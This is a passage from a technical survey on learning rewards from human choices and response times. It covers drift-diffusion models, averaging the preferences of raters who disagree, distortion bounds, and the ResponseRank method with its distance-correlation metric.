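DPO implicitly assigns each answer a reward, without a separate reward model. This reward is proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the answer's probability. Sawarni and colleagues sketch a version of their method that uses these implied rewards. The developer first trains a model with ordinary DPO and takes its implied rewards as $r_0$. The developer then computes $t$ from $r_0$ and trains a new model with the orthogonal loss, using the new model's implied rewards as $r$.

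They present this as future work and have not tested it. It relies on the shortcut for $t$, so it would carry the same risk that the first stage overstates strong preferences. DPO adds no safeguard against this, because its loss also keeps falling as the implied reward difference grows.

### Likelihoods and Gaussian processes

In their talk slides, Sawarni and colleagues explain that they work with averages because the probability density of a response time is an infinite series. For the simple model, this is less of an obstacle than it seems. With a known boundary and non-decision time, the joint density of a choice and its time equals the density for an indifferent rater multiplied by

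$$\exp\!\Big(a\,Y r - \tfrac{1}{2}\,r^2\,T\Big)$$

The series appears only in the first factor, which does not depend on the reward and so does not affect training. The negative logarithm of the rest is, up to scaling, the quadratic loss in the 2025 paper by Echenique and colleagues. That loss needs no time network or rough reward, and it is at least as precise in the table above.

The quadratic loss would therefore be the natural competitor to the orthogonal loss, but Sawarni and colleagues' experiments do not include it. The orthogonal loss may work better with flexible networks that overfit individual answers. If the true difference is 3 and an answer takes only 0.05 time units, the quadratic loss for that answer alone is lowest at an estimated difference of 20, while the orthogonal loss with correct nuisance functions is lowest at 5.6. However, the quadratic loss gives such a quick answer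 little weight, so only a direct comparison could show which loss trains networks better.

The infinite series matters again when a developer has to estimate the boundary or the non-decision time together with the rewards. *Response Time Improves Choice Prediction and Function Estimation for Gaussian Process Models* (Shvartsman, Letham and Keeley, 2023) replaces the exact likelihood with a family of three-parameter skewed distributions. These match the shape of response times, with many quick answers and a long tail of slow ones, and their derivatives are easy to compute, so standard gradient methods can fit them. The 2024 version by Shvartsman and colleagues adds a simpler alternative that stacks Gaussian processes.

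The two approaches suit different data. The loss in Sawarni and colleagues' paper uses only average choices and times, so it can work with large neural networks. A Gaussian process gives uncertainty estimates that are useful when answers are scarce, but the computation needed to fit an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of answers. The likelihood version also makes a stronger assumption, because the whole distribution of times has to be roughly right, not just its mean. But Shvartsman and colleagues tested their models on data from people, so their improved predictions, unlike the Pick-a-Pic results, are evidence about real response times.

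### Models trained on recorded behaviour

Later work has begun to use data from people, but without the orthogonal loss. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to infer a new rater's rewards from a few examples without retraining. It reports that response times made these inferences more robust on synthetic data and on datasets of human decisions.

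The paper extends its impossibility result for choices alone, described in the first section, to expressive transformers, but the theorem covers only a single-layer network that averages the choices multiplied by the feature differences and applies a fixed matrix. Strong preferences saturate that average, and no fixed matrix can undo the saturation for every rater. Ordinary logistic regression could still recover a rater's rewards from enough varied choices, so response times let a very simple network solve a problem that was already solvable without them.

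In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) predict preferences without assuming a diffusion process. They recorded mouse movements and webcam estimates of gaze while 59 online workers questioned chatbots, then trained a random forest, an average of many decision trees, to predict which of two answers each worker preferred. On 695 comparisons, the random forest was right 64% of the time, while reward models given only the text were right about 55% of the time, regardless of their size. Using the random forest's predictions to train eight language models with DPO raised the improvement in answer quality from 0.12 to 0.35.

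This model's features include how long a worker spent on each answer and how far they read, on the assumption that people read more of an answer they like. The time spent on one answer can therefore indicate which answer the worker prefers, whereas the total time in the drift-diffusion model indicates only how strong the preference is. A developer who recorded only the total would lose what the time on each answer can indicate about which one the worker prefers.

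The 64% is probably somewhat too high because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons on which they later tested the forest. The workers also had to ask at least three questions and spend at least 90 seconds on each topic, so some of the recorded time reflects these rules.

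## Averaging the preferences of anonymous raters who disagree

The estimators in the last two sections assume that all raters have the same rewards. But preference datasets pool answers from many people who disagree, often without recording who gave which answer. A natural aim is to learn the average reward difference across raters. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that this average is the best target for a single system serving different types of user, and that learning it takes more information about the raters than pooled comparison labels contain.

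### Votes and averages

Suppose many people compare answers A and B once each, all with a boundary of 1. Seventy percent mildly prefer B and thirty percent strongly prefer A:

| Group | Share | Drift | Picks A | Mean choice | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly prefer B | 70% | −0.8 | 17% | −0.66 | 0.83 |
| Strongly prefer A | 30% | 3 | 99.8% | 0.995 | 0.33 |
| Everyone | 100% | 0.34 (average) | 42% | −0.17 | 0.68 |

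A is better on average because the minority who prefer it do so almost four times as strongly as the majority prefer the alternative. But each person casts one vote, and only 42% pick A, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled labels gives a drift of about −0.17, which has the wrong sign. More labels make this estimate more precise without correcting the sign.

Dividing the mean choice by the mean time gives −0.24, which also has the wrong sign. For a single rater with $a = 1$, the mean choice equals the drift multiplied by the mean time, so the pooled ratio is an average of the drifts weighted by each rater's mean decision time. Each member of the slow majority counts 2.5 times as much as each member of the quick minority. The quadratic and orthogonal losses from the previous two sections have their minimum at the same ratio, so they have the same problem.

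With more than two options, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled comparisons ranks the options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the share of comparisons it wins. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this in *Distributional Preference Learning* for the case where raters compare all pairs equally often. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The majority gains slightly, while poorer students lose information they need to pay for college.

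The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility if disagreement has the same random spread for every option. But Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case in which the majority prefers the better option in every pair and the fitted ranking is still wrong. They prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

### How much average utility a developer can lose

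Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a rater picks $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta[u(x)-u(y)])$, where $\beta$ is the same for everyone. If each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

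$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many options. If a utility difference of 1 corresponds to the strongest drift in the example above, $\beta$ is 6 and the bound is about 3. Even unlimited labels then can't guarantee more than about a third of the best average utility.

The proof constructs a population whose labels are pure noise. For $\beta = 6$, let 22.6% of people value one special option at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 77.4% value the special option at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The minority's strong preference for the special option cancels the majority's weak preference against it, so every comparison splits 50–50. The special option is worth 0.226 on average and the others 0.077, but a method that uses only the labels can only pick the special option by chance. With many options, it will almost always pick the wrong one.

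This argument assumes that each rater answers only once. With two or more answers per rater, a method could in principle use patterns within each person's answers. However, Gölz and colleagues show that the bound still holds for a broad class of voting rules that includes the Borda count.

Standard RLHF does worse than the bound. Its worst-case distortion is at least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large, and it can grow exponentially in $\beta$ when the penalty for moving away from the starting model confines the system to outputs that raters rarely compared with each other. Nash learning from human feedback instead looks for a system that no other permitted system beats in more than half of comparisons, and it achieves the bound exactly.

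There are also ways to reduce the loss without response times. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) lets the system give different answers to different groups of users. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (2026) studies ranked ballots on which voters also state how strong their preferences are. In its setting, where utilities are distances, rankings alone cannot guarantee a distortion below 3 without randomisation.

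### A weight for every answer

In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique and colleagues add response times to a single pooled dataset with one answer per anonymous rater. In their model, each rater has their own drift, but all share a boundary $a$. They look for a weight $w(t)$ such that a rater's choice multiplied by $w(t)$ equals, on average, that rater's drift, whatever the drift is. With such a weight, the average of all the weighted choices equals the average drift, so the developer doesn't need to know who gave which answer.

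Because a given rater's choice and time are independent and the mean choice is $\tanh(av)$, the weight has to satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[w(T)] = \frac{v}{\tanh(av)}$$

for every drift $v$. Echenique and colleagues prove that exactly one smooth function does this:

$$w(t) = \frac{\sum_{k\ge 0}\left(\frac{m_k^2}{t}-1\right)e^{-m_k^2/2t}}{\sum_{k\ge 0}(-1)^k\, m_k\, e^{-m_k^2/2t}}, \qquad m_k = (2k+1)a$$

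For quick answers, the first term of each sum dominates and the weight is approximately $a/t - 1/a$. For slow answers, it falls towards zero exponentially. With $a = 1$:

| Decision time | Weight $w(t)$ | Plain $1/t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.0 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 3.0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.5 |

In the example, the mean weight is 1.20 for the majority and 3.01 for the minority. Multiplying each group's mean weight by its mean choice gives the correct drifts, −0.8 and 3, which average 0.34 over all raters.

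The estimate is noisy because it depends heavily on the quickest answers. In the example, a single weighted answer has a standard deviation of about 2.6, so it takes roughly 240 answers for the expected average to be two standard errors above zero. When raters do agree, the method needs about 3.2 times as many answers as the plain ratio for a tie, and 1.7 times as many at a drift of 3.

### The boundary from the fastest answers

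The weight depends on $a$, which the developer doesn't know but can infer from the fastest answers. Over a very short time, the noise moves the evidence much further than the drift does, so how often the evidence reaches the boundary almost immediately depends mainly on how far away the boundary is.

Echenique and colleagues average $e^{-\lambda t}$ over all the answers. When $\lambda$ is large, only the fastest answers contribute noticeably. If $L(\lambda)$ is this average, $-\log L(\lambda)/\sqrt{2\lambda}$ approaches $a$ as $\lambda$ grows, but slowly. In one of their simulations, where the true boundary is 1.25, this estimate would still be about 0.11 too low at the value of $\lambda$ they use for 10,000 answers. They remove most of the error by combining two values of $\lambda$:

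$$\hat a = \frac{\log L(\lambda) - \log L(4\lambda)}{\sqrt{2\lambda}}$$

This makes the estimate depend on a few answers. With the same boundary and 10,000 answers, one accidental click after 0.05 time units would lower the estimate from 1.25 to about 0.85.

Non-decision time causes a larger error. If every response time includes the same delay, the estimate grows without limit as $\lambda$ rises with the amount of data. With 10,000 answers, a delay of 0.4 would add about 4.5 to the estimate. In an appendix, Echenique and colleagues use three values of $\lambda$ to estimate the boundary and a constant delay together, and prove that the average drift can still be recovered. They leave delays that vary between answers for future work.

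For chatbot answers that take longer to read, they suggest adding reading difficulty to the features that determine the drift. This misrepresents the delay, because a feature in the drift pushes choices towards one of the options, while reading time slows the rater down without favouring either.

### From one pair to many

To handle many pairs, Echenique and colleagues assume that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features, with different weights for each rater. They multiply each choice by $w(t)$ and regress the results on the feature differences using ordinary least squares. With enough data, this gives the population's average weights, and choosing the option with the highest estimated average reward reduces the distortion to 1.

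The regression requires the pairs a rater sees to be unrelated to the rater's preferences. Assigning pairs at random meets this requirement, but a public website where people write their own prompts probably doesn't, because someone who asks for poems may also care more about style.

The first tests used response times simulated from the drift-diffusion model that the method assumes. In the simpler test, everyone compared the same two options and the average drift was 0.25. In the other, the options had four features, and the raters' weights followed one of four distributions. The Bradley–Terry fit was given the true boundary, but its error still stopped falling as data accumulated. The error of the timed estimator kept falling, and having to estimate the boundary reduced its accuracy only moderately.

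The method removes a fairly small bias in the simplest test. When drifts are spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.75, their mean is 0.25 and the Bradley–Terry fit settles at about 0.22. According to the formulas, even if the boundary is known, the timed estimator has the smaller expected squared error only when the pair has more than about 2,000 answers. If disagreement were as lopsided as in the example above, the correction would be worthwhile with far fewer answers.

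### The test on payments

Echenique and colleagues also reused Amasino and colleagues' data on choices between money now and ten dollars later, this time pooling 13,793 choices by 98 people as if they were anonymous. They drew random samples of up to 5,000 choices and estimated two average weights, one for money and one for delay. They scored each estimated pair of weights by its cosine similarity to a target pair, which is 1 when both pairs point in the same direction.

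With 5,000 choices, the timed estimator reached about 0.998, or about 3.6 degrees from the target, while the Bradley–Terry fit levelled off at 0.993–0.994, or about 6.5 degrees. Both are close, as expected with only two weights to estimate, but the timed estimator was closer at nearly every sample size.

The target is the average of 98 Bradley–Terry fits, one per person, which use only choices. Each fit returns a person's weights multiplied by twice their boundary, so cautious people count for more in the target than they would in an average of drifts. For people whose choices followed a perfectly consistent rule, the length of the fitted weights depends on the penalty term that keeps it finite. But a target built from choices might favour the method that uses only choices, so the timed estimator's lead is some evidence that it corrects for disagreement.

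The test is weaker evidence about the exact weight $w(t)$. It didn't subtract non-decision time from the recorded times, and this delay inflates the two-value boundary estimate that the test also used. If the times include 0.4 seconds of reading and clicking, the boundary estimate at 5,000 answers is about 4.2 too high. For times of a few seconds, the weight is then roughly proportional to $1/t$, so the method amounts to a regression on choice divided by time. The score ignores the scale of the estimate, so it couldn't detect this. Echenique and colleagues write that the experiment is "not an identification claim", because people follow the drift-diffusion model only approximately.

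### Adapting to an unseen rater

An average is a compromise between users, so a developer may prefer to fit each user separately, as Sun, Xu and Wei try to do in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*. Their impossibility theorem, described in the previous section, concerns a one-layer linear-attention model, which multiplies the average product of choice and feature difference by a fixed matrix.

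The proof uses a single feature whose difference is always $+1$ or $-1$. For a rater with weight $\theta$ on this feature, the average product is $\tanh(\theta/2)$, which never exceeds 1. The fixed matrix is then a single number $U$, so the predicted reward difference never exceeds $U$, however strong the rater's preference is. For the training population, the proof puts $U$ below 6, but it drops a factor of two, and the correct value is about 2.6. The model therefore never predicts a choice with more than about 93% confidence, although a rater with $\theta = 6$ makes the same choice 99.8% of the time.

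In this example, the model still predicts the right option every time, and only its probabilities are wrong. With several features, uneven saturation can also distort the features' relative importance and lead to wrong choices.

Sun, Xu and Wei replace each choice with the ratio of mean choice to mean time. This lets them use one fixed matrix, the inverse of the features' covariance matrix, for every rater, including those unlike anyone in the training data. But estimating the means requires several people to answer the same questions, and the proof assumes that they all have identical rewards. The guarantee therefore covers adaptation to a new group whose members share the same rewards, and its error disappears only as the group grows. It doesn't cover a single new user who gives one answer per question.

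The paper also says that any boundary can be absorbed into the reward weights, which works for choices but not for response times. If two raters have the same choice probabilities, one with a boundary of 1 takes four times as long as one with the paper's boundary of $\tfrac{1}{2}$. A new group that is more cautious than the training groups would therefore appear to have weaker preferences.

In the synthetic experiment, the model trained on two types of simulated rater and then met a third. The table gives the share of choices that it predicted correctly:

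| Model | Raters like those in training | New type of rater |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention, choices only | 93.6% | 78.3% |
| Linear attention, with times | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| GPT-2, choices only | 92.5% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2, with times | 90.5% | 87.5% |

Response times greatly improved predictions for the new type of rater but made them worse for familiar types. GPT-2 is a full transformer, so the theorem doesn't explain its drop from 92.5% to 69.4%. It may simply have learned what the training raters were like. The versions with response times were also trained to predict the ratio instead of the choice, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra data.

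The second experiment used recorded choices and response times from the 42 people in the food-gamble study. GPT-2 trained on most of the participants, with a few others held out as a new type. With 4, 8 and 16 examples that included only choices, it correctly predicted 58.1%, 62.5% and 63.1% of the new participants' choices. Adding response times raised these figures to 60.5%, 66.7% and 70.5%. Here times also improved predictions for familiar participants, by 0.2 to 3.5 points. These gains are more persuasive than the synthetic ones because the times came from real people. However, the features included each participant's own ratings of the foods, which a developer rarely has for a new user.

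### Comparing strength between people

An average of drifts is an average of utilities only if a drift of 3 represents the same strength of preference in every rater. The data cannot establish this because, as the second section explained, multiplying a rater's drift, boundary and noise by the same number leaves their choices and response times unchanged. Researchers therefore fix the noise by convention.

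For one rater, this only fixes a unit of measurement, like choosing between metres and feet. When a developer averages over raters, it becomes an assumption that everyone's noise is equally large in terms of utility. In the example, suppose the minority's true drift, boundary and noise are all a third of what the fit assumes, so that the drift is 1 instead of 3. Every choice and time stays the same, but the average drift becomes

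$$0.7 \times (-0.8) + 0.3 \times 1 = -0.26$$

and B is now the better answer. The sign changes once the minority's scale falls below about 62% of the majority's. No amount of data from these raters would reveal which scale is right.

Finding the same fitted boundary for everyone would not settle the question either, because the fit measures each person's boundary relative to their own noise. The minority in the last paragraph would still have a fitted boundary of 1.

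Noise could easily differ between people for reasons unrelated to how much they care. A pharmacist may see immediately which of two answers gives the wrong dose, while a layperson who cares just as much has to work it out. The pharmacist's evidence is less noisy, so the fitted drift is higher and the pharmacist counts for more in the average. The extra influence might be welcome here, but it reflects expertise rather than a stronger preference.

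Echenique and colleagues respond to the problem of comparison by pointing out that a common boundary amounts to a common temperature $\beta$ in the Bradley–Terry model. Gölz and colleagues and Brodkey and colleagues also assume that $\beta$ is the same for everyone. This is a fair reply to critics who work with choices alone, since using response times doesn't introduce the assumption. But the assumption may still be false, and the claim to reach a distortion of 1 depends on it.

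Their other answer comes from social choice theory. Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting procedure based only on rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. In 1977, d'Aspremont and Gevers traced the impossibility to the assumption that people's utilities cannot be compared, and showed that rules such as maximising average utility become possible if utilities can be compared to some extent. Echenique and colleagues argue that such comparisons require a measure of preference intensity, and that response times supply one. Response times can show that one person prefers A to B twice as strongly as C to D, but not whether that person's unit of intensity equals someone else's. The drift-diffusion model settles that only by convention.

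Other conventions can reverse the result. Researchers who study voting often rescale each person's utilities to cover the same range, so that nobody gains influence by reporting larger numbers. With only two options, every difference then becomes $+1$ or $-1$, the average in the example is −0.4, and the majority wins. A developer who uses the drift average has in effect decided that quick, consistent people should have more say. In the Pell Grant case that would probably help the right people, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

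Time-based weights would also be easy to exploit. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that raters already have an incentive to misreport their preferences under the Borda count. Raters who knew about the weights could also gain influence by clicking quickly. With $a = 1$, a rater who clicks after 0.1 time units has as much influence as 58 raters who take 1 unit each.

### When raters are not equally careful

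Even if all raters had equal noise, the method would still wrongly assume that they are equally cautious. In an appendix, Echenique and colleagues prove that when each rater answers once and boundaries differ between raters, the boundary estimate approaches the lowest boundary in the population. This happens because the estimate relies on the fastest answers, which come disproportionately from the least cautious raters.

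They add that the estimate is still approximately right if the boundaries are close together, and that the final error depends on how far apart they are. That error can be large. If the lowest boundary is 1 and the developer uses it for everyone, a rater with a drift of 1 and a boundary of 1.25 contributes about 0.60 to the average instead of 1. A rater with the same drift and a boundary of 2 contributes only about 0.14, because nearly all of this rater's answers come after the weight has fallen close to zero. The estimate would mostly reflect the preferences of the raters with the lowest boundaries.

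Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating a separate boundary for each group of raters that the developer can observe, such as those using the same interface or doing the same type of task. This helps to the extent that caution varies between groups rather than within them. A more direct solution is to record a pseudonym for each rater and collect several answers from each one. This gives up the method's main attraction, that it needs no identities, but a pseudonym is as easy to log as a response time. With enough answers per person, the developer could estimate each rater's boundary separately, although comparing people would still require assuming equal noise.

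## Learning from the order of response times

The estimators in the last three sections convert response times into reward differences. To use them, the developer must know each rater's boundary and non-decision time or assume that all raters share them. A less demanding approach uses only the order of the times. If a rater answers one comparison faster than a similar one, the developer infers that the rater's preference is stronger in the faster comparison, but not how much stronger.

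### Finding the better option without a noise model

*Time will tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) works out what such an inference can establish. In its model, the difference in value between A and B takes a random value around its true average each time a person faces the choice, because tastes and perceptions vary. The person picks A if the difference is positive and B if it is negative, and answers faster the further it is from zero. The inference doesn't require knowing how much faster, as long as the same rule applies to both options.

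In this model, one can learn nothing about the average difference from choices alone without assuming something about the shape of the noise. The paper's example is a choice between a 1-in-20 chance of winning 20 and a certain payment of 1, made by a person whose appetite for risk varies from one occasion to the next. The person prefers the certain payment on 60% of occasions, by at most 0.83 units of utility, and the gamble on the other 40%, by up to 2.31 units. On average, the gamble is better by 0.05 units. Anyone who assumes symmetric noise, as the Bradley–Terry model does, will conclude from the choices that the certain payment is better.

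Response times can guard against this mistake. Let $p$ be the share of answers that go to A, and let $F_A(t)$ and $F_B(t)$ be the shares of the A answers and of the B answers that arrive by time $t$. A is at least as good as B on average if

$$F_B(t) \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,F_A(t) \quad \text{for every } t$$

This amounts to counting the answers from fastest to slowest and keeping a running total for A and for B. The condition holds if A's total never falls below B's. Suppose 60 of 100 answers go to A, but the answers that take less than a second include 12 for A and 16 for B. A is behind at that point, so the condition fails even though A gets more answers overall.

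The condition works because the average of the fluctuating difference $d$ depends only on how often it is large in each direction:

$$\mathbb{E}[d] = \int_0^\infty \big[P(d > s) - P(d < -s)\big]\,ds$$

The A answers that have arrived by a given time are those with $d$ above some size $s$, and the B answers are those with $d$ below $-s$. If A is never behind in the tally, then for every $s$, $d$ is above $s$ at least as often as it is below $-s$. The integral then has no negative part, so the average of $d$ can't be negative. The exact link between size and speed doesn't matter, because the condition covers every time and therefore every size.

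The condition may rank neither option above the other, but it never ranks A above B when most people choose B, because A must also be ahead once all the answers are in. In the gamble example, the fastest answers all go to the gamble and most answers go to the certain payment, so neither option meets the condition. The same happens in the previous section's example, where a majority mildly preferred B and a minority strongly preferred A. By the drift-diffusion formulas, the earliest answers favour A by about four to one, but 58% of all answers go to B. A Bradley–Terry fit wrongly picks B there, while this condition picks neither. Using the weight $w(t)$ correctly picks A, but requires much stronger assumptions.

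*Time will tell* also proves that the condition always identifies the better option if the data come from a model with symmetric noise, or from a drift-diffusion model with constant or falling boundaries. Adding unrelated noise to the response times of a typical symmetric model doesn't change this. A developer who believes in one of these models therefore loses nothing by using the condition, but may not benefit from it. In the simple drift-diffusion model, choice and time are independent, so the condition just identifies the option that was chosen more often.

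The developer needs a lot of data to estimate the full distribution of response times for each option, either from one person who answers the same question many times or from many people who answer it once. With many people, the result concerns the population's average utility, and people's speed must be unrelated to their preferences. The paper compares this requirement to the assumption that utility units are comparable between people, which is hard to justify (see the previous section). In a small sample, whichever option receives the fastest answer is ahead at that moment, so in practice a developer would need a statistical test instead of a literal tally.

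### From direction to strength

If the noise is symmetric, the choices already show which option is better, and the response times can show which of two preferences is stronger. Suppose A beats C in 80% of answers and B beats C in 60%. The difference between A and C fluctuates, and it falls below zero in the 20% of answers that favor C. By symmetry, it exceeds twice its average in another 20%. These are the fastest answers for A, and they make up a quarter of all answers for A. The slowest of them therefore took as long as an answer takes when the difference is exactly twice the average.

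So the 25th percentile of the times for A measures the strength of the preference for A over C. For B against C, we use the 67th percentile, because 40 divided by 60 is two thirds. The pair with the shorter time at its own percentile has the stronger preference. If that pair is A and C, A must be better than B, even if nobody has compared the two. A shorter average or median time doesn't always mean a stronger preference.

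With the further assumption that the noise has the same shape for every pair, response times also give the probability that A beats B, so the developer doesn't have to assume that choice probabilities follow a logistic curve. Suppose A beats C 90% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time. The developer finds the time by which two thirds of the answers choosing B over C have arrived, then checks what percentage of the answers choosing A over C have arrived by that time. If 83% have, A should beat B in 0.9 × 0.83 = 75% of comparisons, which is also the Bradley–Terry prediction. If only 70% have, A should beat B in 63% of comparisons.

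These results are least practical when choices are nearly unanimous, which is also when they would be most useful for reward learning. If A wins 99% of the time, the relevant figure is roughly the 1st percentile of response times, and estimating it takes hundreds of answers on the same pair.

In *Time is Knowledge*, Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) extend the theory by showing which conclusions can be drawn under which assumptions about speed. They also tested it on recorded response times. In one experiment, the way a choice was presented pushed people towards one of two options. They used response times to estimate how many people truly preferred each option, then compared the estimate with the choices people made under a neutral presentation. They call the estimate "strikingly accurate", and it outperformed the other methods they tried. To account for people who are generally fast or slow,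 they suggest adjusting each person's times by how long that person takes on a baseline question.

### Ranking comparisons by speed

A preference dataset with one answer per pair has no distribution of times for any pair. ResponseRank, the method of Kaufmann and colleagues, therefore compares single times from different pairs, but only within groups where the comparison is fair. It has four steps:

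1. Sort the comparisons into groups, for example by rater, by text length or by both.
2. Write each comparison with the chosen option first, and give it a strength $s = r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})$ from the reward model in training.
3. Rank the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest, and add an imaginary comparison with a strength of zero, the anchor, at the bottom.
4. Adjust the reward model to make these rankings as probable as possible.

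The fourth step uses the Plackett–Luce model, which builds a ranking from the top down. It picks the first item with probability proportional to $e^{s}$, then picks the second from the remaining items in the same way, and so on. For $k$ comparisons in order of speed, the probability of the ranking is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_{i+1}} + \dots + e^{s_k} + 1}$$

where the 1 in the denominator is the anchor, since $e^0 = 1$. The anchor keeps the direction of each choice in the loss. A negative strength means that the reward model prefers the option the rater rejected, and it makes a ranking with the anchor at the bottom less probable.

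The table adapts the paper's example of a group of four comparisons, with one response time changed to avoid a tie. It compares two reward models that assign the same four strengths in opposite orders.

| Response time | Strength in model 1 | Strength in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 s | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 1.7 s | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 1.8 s | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 2.3 s | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Anchor | 0 | 0 |
| **Probability of the ranking** | **4.3%** | **0.7%** |
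| **Bradley–Terry probability of the four choices** | **27%** | **27%** |

Both models correctly predict all four choices, so the Bradley–Terry loss can't distinguish them. The ranking loss is lower for the first model, which gives larger reward differences to the faster answers.

In a group with only one comparison, the formula becomes

$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + 1} = \sigma(s)$$

which is the Bradley–Terry probability. ResponseRank therefore includes the standard method as a special case, and a developer can add comparisons without a recorded time as groups of one. In larger groups, the loss acts roughly like Bradley–Terry on each choice plus a further term for each pair of comparisons, which favours a larger strength for the faster one.

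Using only the order of response times removes several of the problems from earlier sections. A constant non-decision time adds the same amount to every response time, so it doesn't change the ranking. If each group contains a single rater, differences in caution between raters no longer matter. The developer doesn't need repeated answers, a formula for the mean time or a second network to predict it.

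The order of the differences is also more informative than it might seem. If a rater strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, then B must be better than C. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 proof that, for a rich enough set of options, a complete ordering of the differences determines the rewards up to the choice of a zero and a unit. A real dataset provides much less information, because it orders the comparisons only within each group, and with errors.

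### What the ranking loss still assumes

ResponseRank doesn't need a model of how people decide, but it does use the Plackett–Luce model, which implies a rate at which the order of response times will be wrong. Single response times may be much noisier than that. Suppose a rater follows the simple drift-diffusion model and makes two comparisons, with reward differences of 3 and 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale. The rater will answer the comparison with the larger difference faster only 64% of the time. Plackett–Luce, with the anchor ranked last, gives 85%.

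The weaker preference therefore gets the faster answer more than twice as often as the formula predicts. Each time this happens, the loss pulls the two reward differences closer together. If the times contain no information, their order is random and the loss pulls all the differences in a group towards a common value. Uninformative times are therefore harmful, because they erase some of the information about preference strength that a reward model learns from choices alone.

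A noisy signal does more harm in larger groups, because they contain more pairs to get wrong. When Kaufmann and colleagues trained on deliberately random rankings, groups of four did much worse than groups of two, but larger groups did better when the signal was informative. The best group size therefore depends on how noisy the signal is, which the developer may not know.

### The Pearson Distance Correlation

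Accuracy tests count how often a reward model picks the right option, so they don't show whether it has learned the size of the differences. Kaufmann and colleagues propose a separate measure, the Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC). It draws many random pairs of items and computes two numbers for each pair, the size of the true reward difference and the size of the predicted one, both without their signs. The PDC is the ordinary correlation between the two:

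$$\text{PDC} = \mathrm{Corr}\big(|r(x) - r(x')|,\; |\hat r(x) - \hat r(x')|\big)$$

A PDC of 1 means that the predicted distances are correct except for their unit of measurement, and 0 means that they are unrelated to the true ones. If three items have true rewards of 0, 1 and 10 and the model predicts 0, 1 and 2, it ranks them correctly, but its PDC over the three pairs is only 0.59. Multiplying all the predictions by ten, or adding five to each, does not change the PDC. Standard calibration measures, by contrast, depend on the scale of the rewards.

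The PDC doesn't measure the direction of preferences. A model that reverses every preference but keeps the distances scores a perfect 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. It also separates distance from order less cleanly than the paper suggests. If the true rewards are evenly spaced, a model that has learned only the rank order of the items will also score 1.

Computing the PDC requires the true rewards, which are unknown for real preferences. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest replacing them with the rewards from a Bradley–Terry model trained on the whole dataset, then scoring models trained on smaller parts of it. But where choices are nearly unanimous, the full-data model has the weakness that response times are meant to correct.

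### Results with simulated times

The first experiments gave ResponseRank 50 training comparisons between items with 20 random features. A random neural network supplied the true rewards, and the researchers repeated each experiment 100 times. They generated the choices and times in three ways:

- In the exact version, the simulated rater always picks the better option, and the time is a fixed decreasing function of the reward difference.
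- In the random version, the choices follow Bradley–Terry, and the times vary around the same decreasing function.
- In the third version, a drift-diffusion model produces both the choices and the times.

The simulated raters in the second and third versions picked the worse option about 8% of the time. Each comparison also belonged to one of five groups, representing raters of different speeds, and the program multiplied all the response times in a group by the same random number. The slowest group typically took almost ten times as long as the fastest.

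The table gives the PDC and then the accuracy on new comparisons. "Shuffled" is ResponseRank with the times randomly reassigned, and "Ungrouped" is ResponseRank without the grouping by speed.

| Source of the data | Bradley–Terry | ResponseRank | Shuffled | Ungrouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.53, 77.7% | 0.67, 82.1% | 0.27, 69.0% | 0.42, 73.3% |
| Random | 0.53, 76.9% | 0.68, 80.8% | 0.26, 67.3% | 0.38, 71.0% |
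| Drift-diffusion | 0.50, 76.3% | 0.56, 77.7% | 0.23, 67.2% | 0.33, 69.9% |

ResponseRank did best in all three versions and matched the Bradley–Terry results with 61–83% of the data, or about 30 to 42 comparisons instead of 50. The gain was smallest with drift-diffusion times, which were the noisiest. With shuffled times, the PDC was roughly half what it was with no times, as one would expect if a random order makes the differences more similar.

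The ungrouped version also did worse than Bradley–Terry throughout. The paper's text says it did slightly better, but its tables don't support this. When the rankings mix fast and slow raters, the order of response times mostly reflects who answered, and using the times gives worse results than ignoring them.

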